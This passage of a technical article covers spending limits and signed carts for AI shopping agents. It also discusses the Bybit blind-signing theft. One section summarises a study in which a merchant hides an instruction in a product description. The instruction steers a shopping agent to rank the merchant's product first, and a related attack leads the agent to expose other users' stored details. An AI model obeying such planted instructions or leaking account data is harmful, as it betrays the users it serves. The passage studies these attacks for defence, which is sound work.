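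Leaving out the hash of the terms is worse than any of these, because a deal object with a link instead of the hash looks complete. Suppose the object links to the supplier's conditions of sale, which on the day of signing allow free returns for 30 days. A week later the supplier edits the page to add a 20% restocking charge, which would be $1,900 on this order. The link and the object's hash stay the same, so both signatures still verify. *On the intersection of Ricardian and Smart Contracts* (Grigg, 2015) makes the same objection to pointing a smart contract (a program that carries out a deal automatically) at a web page, because someone can intercept the address and the page can change or disappear.

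If the object contains a hash of the conditions, the edited page no longer matches that hash. The buyer has to keep a copy of the original, since nobody can reconstruct a text from its hash. The conditions may also contain links, perhaps to a list of surcharges. A hash of the conditions can reveal a change to the link but not to the list, which needs its own hash.

The price can change even when the text is frozen. A clause that ties the price to the cost of timber could push the bill past $10,000 without changing any hash. Such clauses can be valid. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because its terms draw on data that changes (UNCITRAL 2025). A limit checker can't interpret a timber clause, but it can reject any terms whose hash isn't on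 a list that the buyer's lawyers have approved. The lawyers can leave out terms that let the total change.

### When the chat and the offer disagree

Agents that negotiate in ordinary sentences may also send each other structured offers, and the price in the chat can differ from the price in the offer. Suppose the supplier's agent agrees in the chat to $47.50 per chair, but its structured offer lists 5250 cents, which makes the real total $10,880. If the buyer's model passes the chat price to the limit checker, the checker calculates $9,880 and approves. The agent then signs the structured offer, and the chain owes $880 more than its limit. This is the same wrong-source failure as in the laptop example, except that the wrong source is a chat message instead of a product page.

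The checker has to read the structured offer, because that is what the agent will sign. It would then find $10,880 and reject the deal. But with a limit of $11,000 it would accept, and the chain would pay $5 more per chair than its agent negotiated. A spending limit catches a discrepancy only if the price goes over the limit. The model can help by comparing the offer with the chat and alerting a person when they differ, as long as it can't overrule a rejection by the checker.

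Both parties should also sign the same object. If the buyer signs a purchase order at $47.50 and the supplier signs a confirmation at $52.50, both signatures are valid, but neither side has the other's signature on its own price. It's better for the supplier to sign the deal object first. The buyer's checker then reads that object, and the buyer's agent signs the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues suggest a signing procedure that stores the signature inside the JSON object, so a verifier must remove it before recomputing the canonical form. With two signers this gets confusing, because the second must know whether the first signature is part of the deal. Storing both signatures outside the object avoids the problem.

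The conditions of sale can include an entire agreement clause, which states that the signed object replaces anything the agents said earlier. Without one, the supplier's chat message may still matter in court.

### Which version counts in law

UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves open whether the chat or the structured offer sets the contract's terms. Under it, a contract isn't invalid just because its terms are in computer code or because no person reviewed it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the provision on code isn't meant to displace other law on determining and interpreting contract terms, and code sometimes only carries out a contract whose terms are elsewhere. A court could therefore treat the structured offer as the contract, or as a faulty record of a deal made in the chat.

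The Model Law is clearer about responsibility. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The café chain couldn't disown the order merely by blaming its agent.

An article that countries can leave out may give the chain a way to dispute the higher price. It stops one party from relying on an automated action if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other didn't expect it. The supplier's agent had just agreed to $47.50, so the supplier would struggle to deny knowing that $52.50 was unexpected. The chain would find it harder to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the higher price, because its limit checker had read the $52.50 before the agent signed. The supplier could argue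 that a buyer with that information should have expected the bill.

The Law Commission concluded in November 2021 that the existing law of England and Wales can support contracts that run partly or wholly as code, according to its *Smart contracts* page. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) describes hybrid contracts, with some obligations in natural language and others in code, and the law firm CPB Law expects most disputes to arise from these. English courts normally ask what a term would mean to a reasonable person who knew the background. For coded terms, Slaughter and May explain, the Commission suggested asking what they would mean to someone who understands code. Such a person would read 5250 in a field called `unit_price_cents` as $52.50, but that doesn't show which price the parties agreed on. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Commission encourages parties to say whether the code or the natural-language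 version takes precedence.

Law360's *Avoiding Smart Contract Conflicts Despite Ambiguity* (2020) argues that if the parties agreed in English and someone then translated the terms into code, the code can't contain the terms as agreed. This is a good reason to have the parties agree to the deal object itself, instead of writing it up from the chat afterwards.

Even then, a court can look beyond the deal object. Grigg accepts that the contract is the agreement between the parties, that a document is only the best record of it, and that a court can add or strike out clauses. The European Law Institute's *ELI Principles on Blockchain Technology Smart Contracts and Consumer Protection* (2023) also includes the principle that consumer protection prevails over coded transactions. The principles aren't legislation, but a court that followed them wouldn't let a seller use a correctly hashed deal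 object to take away a shopper's legal right to return a laptop.

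## 2025: signers approve transactions they cannot read

In the chair order, the checker hashes the same deal object it has just read. If it accepted a hash from someone else without recomputing it, the hash would protect nobody. Cryptocurrency users routinely approve transactions without recomputing the hash. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after its staff, using valid signatures, approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens.

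### Blind signing

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and people move money on it by signing transactions. Some transactions are plain transfers, while others call a smart contract and contain its address and a string of bytes that specify what the contract should do. Many people keep the private key they sign with on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen that serves much the same purpose as the €5,000 signing terminal Spalka and colleagues described.

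Often, though, the device can't interpret the bytes, so it shows a hash or a long hexadecimal string for the signer to approve. *What is Blind Signing?*, by the device maker Ledger, defines blind signing as approving a transaction without knowing or seeing all of its data.

A careful user can still check a transaction. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends confirming on the main computer that the transaction does what the user intended, then comparing its hash with the one on the device. It also recommends then decoding and hashing the transaction on a second computer, in case the first is compromised. This takes several minutes per transaction, and few people, if any, do it routinely.

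### EIP-712 names the fields

One response was to let wallets show a message's contents instead of a string of digits. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, set out a standard under which an application supplies a message as named fields, each with a type such as number or address. The wallet displays the fields and hashes them by fixed rules. A $480 laptop payment in USDC, a digital dollar with six decimal places, could look like this:

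```
Payment(address to,uint256 amount)
to:      0x51c7...
amount:  480000000
```

The wallet signs this hash:

$$h = H\big(\texttt{0x1901} \,\|\, D \,\|\, H(T \,\|\, E)\big)$$

H is the hash function Keccak-256, T is the hash of the first line above, and E contains the encoded values. D, the *domain separator*, is a hash of details such as the application's name and the contract that will verify the signature. It prevents a signature meant for one shop's contract from working at another shop whose messages have the same fields. The two bytes at the start distinguish the message from an ordinary transaction. The standard does not stop a signed message from being used twice, so the contract has to reject repeats.

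This works well for the laptop. But when a field contains a complete call to another contract, the wallet displays the word `data` followed by hexadecimal digits. The hash covers every byte of that call, but the signer can't read it.

### What Bybit's staff saw and what they signed

Bybit had kept the stolen funds in a cold wallet, one that stays disconnected from the internet. A smart contract from the company Safe controlled the funds and released them only with three people's signatures. On the day of the theft, staff were making a routine transfer to a warm wallet, which the exchange uses for everyday business.

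Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in a livestream that all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on Safe's genuine website, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the site's code so that it behaved normally except when Bybit used this wallet. Bybit released an interim report by the security firm Sygnia (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025). Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and had found no compromise of Bybit's own (DL News, *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*). The code was gone from Safe's site two minutes after the theft, according to Sygnia's findings as reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025).

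It is less clear what the hardware devices showed. Zhou, who signed last, said he hadn't checked the transaction data on his Ledger before approving. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how both transactions would have looked in one software wallet and on one hardware wallet that supports EIP-712. The fields differed, but mostly in long hexadecimal strings. On a device without EIP-712 support, the signers would have had to sign blind.

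| | Transfer on the approval page | Transaction the staff signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's warm wallet | A contract belonging to the attackers |
| Operation type | 0, an ordinary call | 1, run the other contract's code with this wallet's authority |
| Amount | The sum Bybit meant to move | 0 |
| Effect | Moves funds within Bybit | Gives the attackers control of the wallet |

The attackers then emptied the wallet in separate transactions. CertiK lists 401,346 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and several related tokens, and puts the total at $1.46 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

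The table shows a zero for the transaction that handed over $1.46 billion because that transaction didn't itself pay anyone. A rule comparing its amount with a spending limit would therefore have approved it. A limit checker needs to examine what a transaction does as well as how much it pays.

A signer could have exposed the switch by entering the transfer shown on the page into a separate computer, hashing it there, and comparing the result with the hash the device was about to sign. Safe's servers could have caught it too. Rivas and colleagues infer that the servers stored the intended transfer alongside a signature for the substituted transaction, so verifying the first signature would have revealed the mismatch before anyone else signed. Safe has since added this check, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that its servers now reject such mismatches.

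Similar attacks had already cost the exchange WazirX $230 million and the lending platform Radiant Capital $50 million, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

### Hash calculators and policy engines

An independent hash calculator does the comparison just described. After the Bybit hack, CertiK recommended using a separate device that produces a readable code to check against the hardware wallet's screen. The forum discussion *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* suggests having the wallet display its data as a QR code, so that a second device could read it without any typing.

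The user has to compare the whole hash. If people check only the first and last four digits, an attacker could try about four billion variants of a transaction until all eight match. The check also depends on what the user enters into the calculator. At Bybit the page showed the honest transfer, so copying it into the calculator would have produced a hash that didn't match. If the page had shown the malicious transaction, the hashes would have matched, and a signer would have had to notice the strange contents.

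A policy engine is a limit checker for blockchain transactions that decodes each transaction itself and tests the result against rules. Rivas and colleagues think an internal policy engine might have prevented the theft. A rule allowing only ordinary transfers to Bybit's warm wallet would have rejected both the destination and the operation type. It would also have blocked a legitimate token transfer that Bybit made in January using the same operation type, so the exchange would have needed another way to make such transfers.

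The engine also has to act before the last person signs, or hold one of the required keys itself, because Safe's contract accepts a fully signed transaction from anyone. At Bybit, the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves.

Companies now sell these checks. Blockaid offers Cosigner for shared wallets and has worked with Ledger on Transaction Check, a version for ordinary users. Blockaid says these products close the gap that the Bybit attackers exploited, but this is a sales claim, and it doesn't include figures on how many wallets use them.

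### Someone has to write the description

ERC-7730 tries to make the hardware wallet's own screen readable. Ledger started the work, and Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, specify a JSON file, called a descriptor, that explains a contract's functions to wallets. For the laptop payment, a wallet would work roughly like this:

1. It checks that the descriptor applies to this contract on this blockchain.
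2. It matches the call's first four bytes to a function that the descriptor covers, such as `transfer`.
3. It decodes the values, turning 480000000 into 480 USDC and the shop's address into a name from a trusted source.
4. It displays "Send 480 USDC to Laptop Shop".

The signature still covers only the original bytes. The sentence on the screen comes from a file outside the transaction, so a false description changes neither the hash nor the signature. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a worthless token named USDT, after a well-known digital dollar, which makes a transfer look like real money. A token's name could also contain "to vitalik.eth", which would add a false recipient to the sentence. This is close to prompt injection, except that it misleads a person.

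At first, Ledger's security team reviewed every descriptor. In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, became the registry's steward. Anyone can contribute a descriptor and independent reviewers can vouch for it, but each wallet decides which reviewers to trust (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). Developers were still debating how to withdraw a malicious descriptor. In the forum thread *EIP-7730*, one argued that a wallet should distinguish a contract that has no valid descriptor from one whose descriptor reviewers removed as malicious.

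Adoption was still early in late 2026, and the specification was a draft as of that November. Trezor, MetaMask, Fireblocks and other wallet companies had contributed to the project, but the Foundation's launch post didn't give the number of wallets that had switched the feature on. Ledger advertised "over 15 providers" with readable signing in its app. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, from one of the contributing teams, acknowledges how hard it is to extend readable signing to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets.

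ERC-7730 might not have saved Bybit. The malicious call went to a contract that the attackers had deployed three days earlier, so no trustworthy descriptor would have existed for it. For an embedded call without a descriptor, the standard lets a wallet show just a hash, which would have helped if the signers had treated a missing description as a reason to refuse. One participant in *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* doubted that readable text would solve much, because decoded data already provides most of the same information and the user still has to understand it.

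A limit checker should take the amount from the decoded number rather than the displayed sentence, and it should keep its own list of approved tokens and their decimal places.

### Why a simulation can mislead

Wallets and specialist services can also run a transaction on a copy of the ledger before it is signed and show the expected changes, such as "480 USDC out, one laptop voucher in". The result is only valid for the ledger's state at the time of the run.

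Suppose a contract sells laptop vouchers, and the user has already allowed it to withdraw USDC. The signed call contains the instruction "buy voucher 17" but no price, because the contract looks the price up when it runs. The price is $480 in the simulation, but the seller then raises it to $540. When the transaction runs a minute later, the user pays the higher price, even though the signature and the simulator both worked correctly. A dishonest seller could do this deliberately by keeping the price low until the user has signed. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap again, and here a maximum price in the signed call would close it. The currency exchange that Trail of Bits uses as an example has a field for this, `amountInMax`.

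Simulation also failed at Radiant Capital in October 2024, for a different reason. Attackers drained about $50 million, and CertiK reports that neither manual review nor simulations revealed the attack. The compromised interface displayed a legitimate transaction while sending a malicious one to the hardware wallets. Simulating the displayed transaction would have accurately predicted its effects, but not those of the transaction being signed. Nothing in CertiK's account suggests that the ledger changed between simulation and execution.

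Some Ethereum developers want to enforce a transaction's outcome instead of predicting it. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a transaction carry a final test, such as "my USDC balance has fallen by no more than 480". If the test failed, Ethereum would discard the transaction's effects, though the user would still pay the processing fee. A compromised page could leave the test out, so the wallet would need to add it independently. The proposal is a draft, and in October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation described it as one possible approach it was exploring alongside readable signing. Base's *Validity Transactions* describes a related experiment on another blockchain, in which a signed transaction can run only while stated conditions hold, such as an account having a particular balance. Base hasn't confirmed when the feature will launch on its main network.

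### A fixed address with replaceable code

Like the price, the code that a transaction calls can change. Many Ethereum applications use a *proxy*, a contract with a permanent address that forwards each call to a program stored elsewhere. The proxy's owner can replace that program. If this happens after a user signs a call, the signature is still valid, but the call may do something different from what the user reviewed. Bybit's wallet was a proxy, and the attackers changed which program it used without changing its address.

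The signed data would need to include a hash of the program the proxy points to, and something would have to check that hash against the current program when the transaction runs. Hashing the proxy's own code wouldn't help, because that code only looks up where the program is, so the program could change without changing the hash.

A cart number such as `checkout_abc123` is a pointer too, so the merchant could still add the warranty if only the number were hashed.

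## September 2025 to March 2026: the first merchant-signed carts for agents

On September 16, 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In its first version, 0.1, the merchant signs the whole cart, so the agent receives a record of the goods and the total instead of a reference number for them. According to Axios' *Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers* (2025), Google expects AP2 to reassure people about shopping agents as SSL once reassured them about web shops. The comparison is a little odd, because SSL left orders unsigned. AP2 is much more like SET, a protocol that shops rejected in favor of SSL.

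### Three mandates

Version 0.1 splits a purchase into three records called mandates:

| Mandate | Who writes it | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The shopping agent | The user | What the agent may buy, in ordinary language, and until when |
| Cart | The merchant | The merchant, then the user | Items, prices and total |
| Payment | The shopping agent | The user | Order number, total and a token that stands for the card |

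The merchant's own system, not its AI agent, has to sign the cart, and the signature commits the merchant to fulfilling the order at that price. According to the specification's text, the user also signs the cart, but the sample cart contains only the merchant's signature. The user's approval is in the payment mandate's `user_authorization` field.

The payment mandate is separate because the card network and the user's bank need to know that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, but don't normally need to know what was in the cart. SET divided the information between merchant and bank for much the same reason.

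The user signs an intent mandate to let the agent buy something while the user is away. One of AP2's examples is buying two concert tickets on a budget of $1,000. But the sample intent mandate in AP2's message format has no field for a maximum price. It has fields for merchants, product codes, refundability and an expiry date, plus a plain English description, where the budget would have to go. A limit checker can't reliably read a budget out of a sentence. If the agent overspends, the specification suggests comparing the intent mandate with the cart during the dispute, after the user has already paid. Google planned full support for purchases in the user's absence for a later version.

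### Buying the laptop

With the user present, AP2's sample flow has 32 steps. For a laptop with a $500 limit, they come down to these:

1. The user asks for a laptop costing no more than $500. The shopping agent writes down what it understood as an intent mandate, and the user confirms it.
2. The user picks a wallet, which AP2 calls a credentials provider, and chooses store pickup.
3. The merchant's agent creates a cart mandate with the laptop and a total of $480, and the merchant's system signs it.
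4. The shopping agent shows the user the cart and the available cards. The user picks a card, and the wallet supplies a token for it.
5. The shopping agent writes a payment mandate with the order number, the total and the token.
6. The user's device shows both mandates on a trusted surface. The user confirms, and the device signs the approval.
7. The shopping agent sends the payment mandate and the approval to the wallet and to the merchant's agent, which forwards them to the payment processor.
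8. The payment processor gets the card details from the wallet, charges $480 and sends out receipts.

If the merchant adds the $36 warranty before signing, the user sees a total of $516 in step 6 and can refuse. If the merchant adds it after signing, the signature no longer matches the cart. The merchant must collect everything that affects the price, such as the delivery address, before issuing a cart mandate. So the agent can't switch from pickup to home delivery after the user has approved the cart unless it gets a new cart with a new signature.

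These steps include no limit checker because the user does the comparing. A developer could add one after step 3 that verifies the merchant's signature, reads the total from the signed cart and compares it with $500. The checker would need the merchant's genuine public key. Version 0.1 doesn't settle who should issue those keys or why anyone should trust them. Under that version, companies would keep manual lists of approved partners in the meantime.

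### The payment mandate had no field for the cart

In step 6 the user approves a cart and a payment together, so the signature needs to cover both. A third-party version of AP2's data types for the programming language Rust, published on Docs.rs, describes `user_authorization` as binding the user to a hash of each. In simplified form:

$$\text{user authorization} = \mathrm{Sign}_{U}\big(H(\text{cart}),\ H(\text{payment})\big)$$

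This is nearly the same as SET's dual signature.

However, the payment mandate's contents had no field for the cart's hash or number. The hash existed only inside the encoded authorization, and only if a developer had followed the description. Issue 211 in AP2's GitHub repository, *AP2 Human-Present*, reported this gap. According to the issue, the cart and the payment were meant to be two views of the same checkout, but the specification and the code together didn't enforce this. A payment could therefore go through for an amount that didn't match the cart.

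Suppose the user approves a new laptop at $480, and a dishonest merchant then signs a second cart with the same order number and total but a refurbished laptop. Software that compares only the order number and total will miss the swap. Or suppose the cart total is $480 but the payment mandate is for $540. Each record is valid on its own, so the mismatch goes unnoticed unless a program compares them.

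An earlier report on GitHub, *Security Inconsistencies Between Specification and Implementation in Mandate Design*, had listed other mismatches between AP2's documents and its code. For example, the code had no field for the user's signature on an intent mandate, so a compromised agent could rewrite the limits it was supposed to obey.

On April 29, 2026, pull request 251, chopmob-cloud's *fix* (2026), proposed a repair that would add two fields to the payment mandate, `cart_mandate_id` and `cart_mandate_hash`. The hash would cover the cart in RFC 8785's canonical form, so that programs in Python, Go and TypeScript would all compute the same value. By May 12, GitHub listed the pull request as closed, not merged, so the project hadn't adopted it in that form. AP2 had reached version 0.2 by then, and its *Checkout Mandate* now requires a hash of the merchant-signed checkout.

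Developers could also get the binding from a related standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). By January 2026, its *AP2 Mandates* extension required the user's checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full checkout response, including the merchant's signature, so the user's signature also covers the merchant's. UCP also describes payment mandates as specific to a checkout hash, the link that version 0.1's own data model lacked.

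Months later, people were still adding the link from outside. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a draft by one person, proposes a record that holds a hash of the cart mandate and a hash of the payment mandate, for use when someone holds the money until delivery. Software must record whether it hashed a canonical form or the exact bytes it kept. The proposal has a weakness that the pull request didn't have. The user never signs the record, so it shows which cart and payment some company put together, but not that the user approved them as a pair.

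### The merchant's server keeps the checkout

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* credits to Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, keeps the cart on the merchant's server. The merchant returns the current cart with every response, so agents can display it "without guessing", according to the protocol's guide for businesses. In Adyen's version, the payment company asks the merchant's system to check stock and calculate the totals, then passes the result to the agent. Adyen also tells developers to keep the secret key for these calls out of anything the agent can read.

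The spending control is in the payment token. In the sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the token's allowance covers a single payment to one named merchant, for one checkout session, until the end of 2025. The `max_amount` field caps the payment at 10000 cents, or $100. Under the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a payment provider or card vault issues the token, and OpenAI forwards it to the merchant when the buyer checks out in ChatGPT.

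For the laptop, `max_amount` would be 50000, so the token wouldn't allow the merchant to charge $540. Because the limit applies to the charge itself, it holds even if the model reported $480 and the merchant added the warranty a second before the charge. As with any limit, ordinary software has to set `max_amount`, not the model.

A cap equal to the user's limit also lets the merchant add charges. With a $480 cart and a $500 cap, the merchant could add a $20 handling fee and still get paid. A developer's wallet project, *Agentic checkout*, avoids this by fetching the session directly from the merchant and discarding the agent's version of the cart. It checks the merchant, the product categories, the price of each item and the total, then requests a token for exactly that total, which would be $480 for the laptop. But the agent supplies the spending ceiling along with the session number, so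 a firm limit would have to be in the wallet's own rules.

The allowance names the checkout session but not its contents, so the token would also pay for a refurbished laptop at the same price.

### x402: an amount and an address

x402 takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". A program asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price and an address to pay. The program's wallet signs a payment and the program repeats its request with the signed payment attached. In the usual arrangement for USDC, the signature covers the payer, the recipient, the amount, a time window and a number that prevents reuse. AP2 points developers to software that combines x402 with Google's standard for messages between agents, and says it will bring the two payment protocols closer together.

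Checking the limit is fairly easy here. The checker decodes the payment that the wallet is about to sign and compares the amount with the limit. That is the amount that will move, so the price comes from the right source unless the developer takes it from the model instead. The checker also needs a list of approved addresses, because an address doesn't show who owns it. It should keep a running total too, since an agent could stay within a $500 limit on each payment and still spend $5,000 over ten payments.

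Like dynamic linking, the signature leaves out the goods, but with dynamic linking a person at least sees the amount before approving it.

### Is a cap on the charge enough?

The three designs give a limit checker different things to read:

| Design | What the limit applies to | Who can enforce it | Are the goods covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 version 0.1 | The total in the merchant-signed cart | The user, or a checker that reads the cart | Yes, if the approval contains the cart's hash |
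| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The merchant's actual charge | The payment provider | No |
| x402 | The amount in the payment to be signed | The payer's wallet | No |

A cap on the actual charge is hard to improve on as a check on the price of a single, immediate payment. It catches misread pages, false reports from the model and late changes to the cart, as long as they push the charge over the limit. It also works without merchants' public keys or an agreed cart format. A checker that reads a signed cart can match this only if a later step ensures that the charge equals the cart's total, and version 0.1 lacked that step, as documented in issue 211.

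The cap limits what leaves the account, but the user may owe more. If the café chain's agent signs the furniture contract at $10,880, a $10,000 cap blocks the payment, but the supplier can still claim the money. Similarly, a subscription's first payment of $30 passes a $100 cap even if the contract runs for a year and costs $360. In both cases the checker has to read the contract before the agent signs it, because refusing the payment later doesn't cancel the deal.

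A cap also does nothing to stop charges below it, including the one for the refurbished laptop. It makes sense to use both methods when the merchant supports them, with a token for exactly the signed cart's total and an approval that includes the cart's hash. The token then blocks a higher charge, and the hash exposes a substitution at the same price.

### Steering the agent to a different product

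A signature on a cart can't show why the agent chose what's in it. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this by building a shopping system on AP2's flow for users who are present. Its four agents, which handled shopping, selling, payment processing and credential management, all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the request was for new outdoor basketball shoes.

In the "Branded Whisper" attack, a dishonest merchant hides an instruction in a product description, such as an order to always rank that product first. The merchant has no access to keys, credentials or the payment system. The agent never put an irrelevant product first in 10 trials without the attack, but it put the merchant's product first in all 10 trials with it. In six of those, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, for example on brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted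 the request, so it's harder to say how much the hidden instruction contributed.

In the "Vault Whisper" attack, a dishonest user asked the system for other people's stored details. The system exposed another account's data in 2 of 10 trials and partially attempted to get it in 3 more. One failure happened because the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking again.

The experiment consisted of only those 30 trials. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, and two out of ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. The researchers used one shopping request and one model from 2025, and wrote the attacks by hand. They counted a Branded Whisper attack as successful if the product ranked first, whether or not anyone paid for it. In AP2's flow, the user would still see the cart and could reject the shoes. The study is good evidence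 that the attack can work, but not of how often it would succeed in real shops.

A limit checker would have restricted the attack but not stopped it. If the promoted shoes cost $90 and the limit is $100, the signed cart is genuine and the checker approves it. If they cost $140, a checker that reads the signed total rejects the cart, even if the agent recommends the shoes. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside content before the model reads it and checking sensitive actions with software outside the model. The second measure would help against the Vault Whisper attack, because the credentials provider could refuse any request for an account other than the one that had logged in.

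### Using the same approval twice

A mandate for the right laptop at the right price can still lead to overspending if someone uses it more than once. Suppose an agent sends a $480 payment, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent tries again. A limit checker that checks each request separately approves both, and if both go through, the user pays $960.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a team at eBay, argue that AP2 didn't require verifiers to prevent this. They also point out that an attacker could copy a valid mandate from a system's logs, or redirect one to a different merchant. Their proposed verifier sits between the agent and the merchant or payment provider, and works in four steps:

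1. It verifies the mandate's signature and rejects mandates older than a set time.
2. It hashes details of the request, including the merchant, and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate.
3. It looks up the mandate's one-time number in a shared list. If the number is already there, it rejects the request, and otherwise it adds the number in the same operation, so two simultaneous requests can't both pass.
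4. It forwards the request.

The team tested the verifier in a simulation with a mock merchant, then switched off the context check in step 2, the one-time number in step 3, or both:

| Checks in use | Same mandate, same purchase | Same mandate, different context | Redirected mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| With the context check | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
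| With the one-time number | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

If the one-time number is the only check, a mandate that an attacker diverts before its first use will pass, because its number isn't yet on the list of used numbers. The context check alone would let the agent repeat a request to the right merchant, since all the details match.

The headline result, 100% of attacks stopped against 0% for the baseline, is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline had neither check and was bound to miss attacks that only those checks can catch. The table is more useful because it shows that a developer needs both checks. But its results come from a simulation, and the baseline left out the protection against duplicate charges that many real payment systems have.

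The checks add little overhead. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds per request. Checking the signature, which any verifier has to do, took 2.5 milliseconds of that, so the two additions took about 1.2 milliseconds. The list of one-time numbers took up about 12 MB at most, but that figure is too low for steady traffic. The memory test ran for only 10 seconds, so even when the verifier was set to keep numbers for five minutes, it never had more than about 100,000 to store. Five full minutes at the same rate would produce 3 million numbers, which would take up about 360 MB at the same size per number. A server can handle that easily, but an authorization to buy something whenever its price drops might have to last for weeks.

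Lan and colleagues also say their verifier needs no change to AP2's mandate format. That's hard to reconcile with step 2, which relies on a context hash inside the signed mandate, because AP2's sample payment mandate has no field for one.

The choice of details in that hash matters for the laptop as well. The minimum set is

$$H_{ctx} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{task} \,\|\, \text{agent} \,\|\, \text{merchant} \,\|\, \text{scope})$$

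where *scope* is the kind of action that the mandate allows. Neither the cart nor the total is on the list. If the merchant swaps the new laptop for the refurbished one during the same task, all four values stay the same and the verifier forwards the request. The design lets developers add other details to the hash, and the cart's own hash would be the obvious one to add.

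## April 2026: one checkout hash shared by purchase and payment

On April 28, 2026, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which adds the link described as missing in issue 211. The merchant signs a record of the checkout, and the hash of that record goes into both the authorization to buy and the authorization to pay. A payment approved for a new laptop no longer matches a cart with a refurbished one, even if the order number and total are the same.

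The release also covers purchases made while the user is away. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

Version 0.2 has two mandates, down from three in version 0.1. The *Checkout Mandate* covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The *Payment Mandate* covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. A *closed* mandate approves one specific checkout or payment. An *open* mandate sets constraints that a later closed mandate has to meet.

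### What the two mandates contain

The merchant's signed record is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a string with three encoded parts: a header that names the signature algorithm, the checkout, and the signature. The closed mandates have these required fields:

| Field | Mandate | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `vct` | Both | The type and version, such as `mandate.checkout.1` |
| `checkout_jwt` | Checkout | The merchant's signed record |
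| `checkout_hash` | Checkout | The hash of that record |
| `transaction_id` | Payment | The same hash |
| `payee` | Payment | The merchant receiving the money |
| `payment_amount` | Payment | The amount and currency, such as 48000 and USD |
| `payment_instrument` | Payment | The card or account that pays |

The link between the mandates is simply that

$$\text{checkout\_hash} = \text{transaction\_id} = H(\text{checkout\_jwt})$$

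where H is SHA-256 unless the mandate names another hash function. The example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of gold sneakers for $199. Both of its mandates contain the same 43-character hash, which begins `NivWhuqf`.

The hash covers the encoded text as the merchant sent it, including the signature, so the JSON doesn't have to be in canonical form. Everyone has to keep that exact text, though, because decoding the checkout and encoding it again may change the hash.

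The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount constraint as a whole number of cents but gives `100.50` as an example. If a developer followed the example and wrote a $500 limit as `500.00`, a verifier that reads the value as cents would apply a $5 limit, and the laptop order would fail. The budget constraint could allow overspending instead, because its definition gives no unit and its example is `1000.00`. If a developer enters $1,000 as 100000 cents and the verifier reads the value as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000.

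### Buying the laptop with the user present

With the user there to approve the cart, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout record for the laptop at $480.
2. The agent gets the user's payment options from the credential provider and picks a card.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves, perhaps with a fingerprint. It then signs both.
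5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares `checkout_hash` with the hash of its latest checkout record, then asks its processor for the payment.
7. The processor verifies the Payment Mandate inside the token and checks that `transaction_id` matches the merchant's hash.
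8. The merchant and the processor send out signed receipts.

If the $36 warranty gets into the cart after the user approves, the merchant's latest record has a new hash, and the merchant must reject the order at step 6. The order also fails at that step if the agent edits the cart inside an approved mandate, because the signature no longer verifies. A thief who steals the Payment Mandate to pay for their own phone might reach step 7, where the processor would find that the phone's checkout has a different hash.

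All of this assumes the screen in step 4 shows what the user is signing. AP2 requires the trusted surface to display the mandates' contents, but in a sample request to a digital wallet, the agent supplies the confirmation screen's text separately from the mandates. The text describes one adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. Developers don't have to follow the sample, but a wallet that showed this text without comparing it with the mandates would repeat the failure at Bybit, because a compromised agent could show the rabbit's description while the user signed for something else. It's safer for the wallet to build its screen from the mandates.

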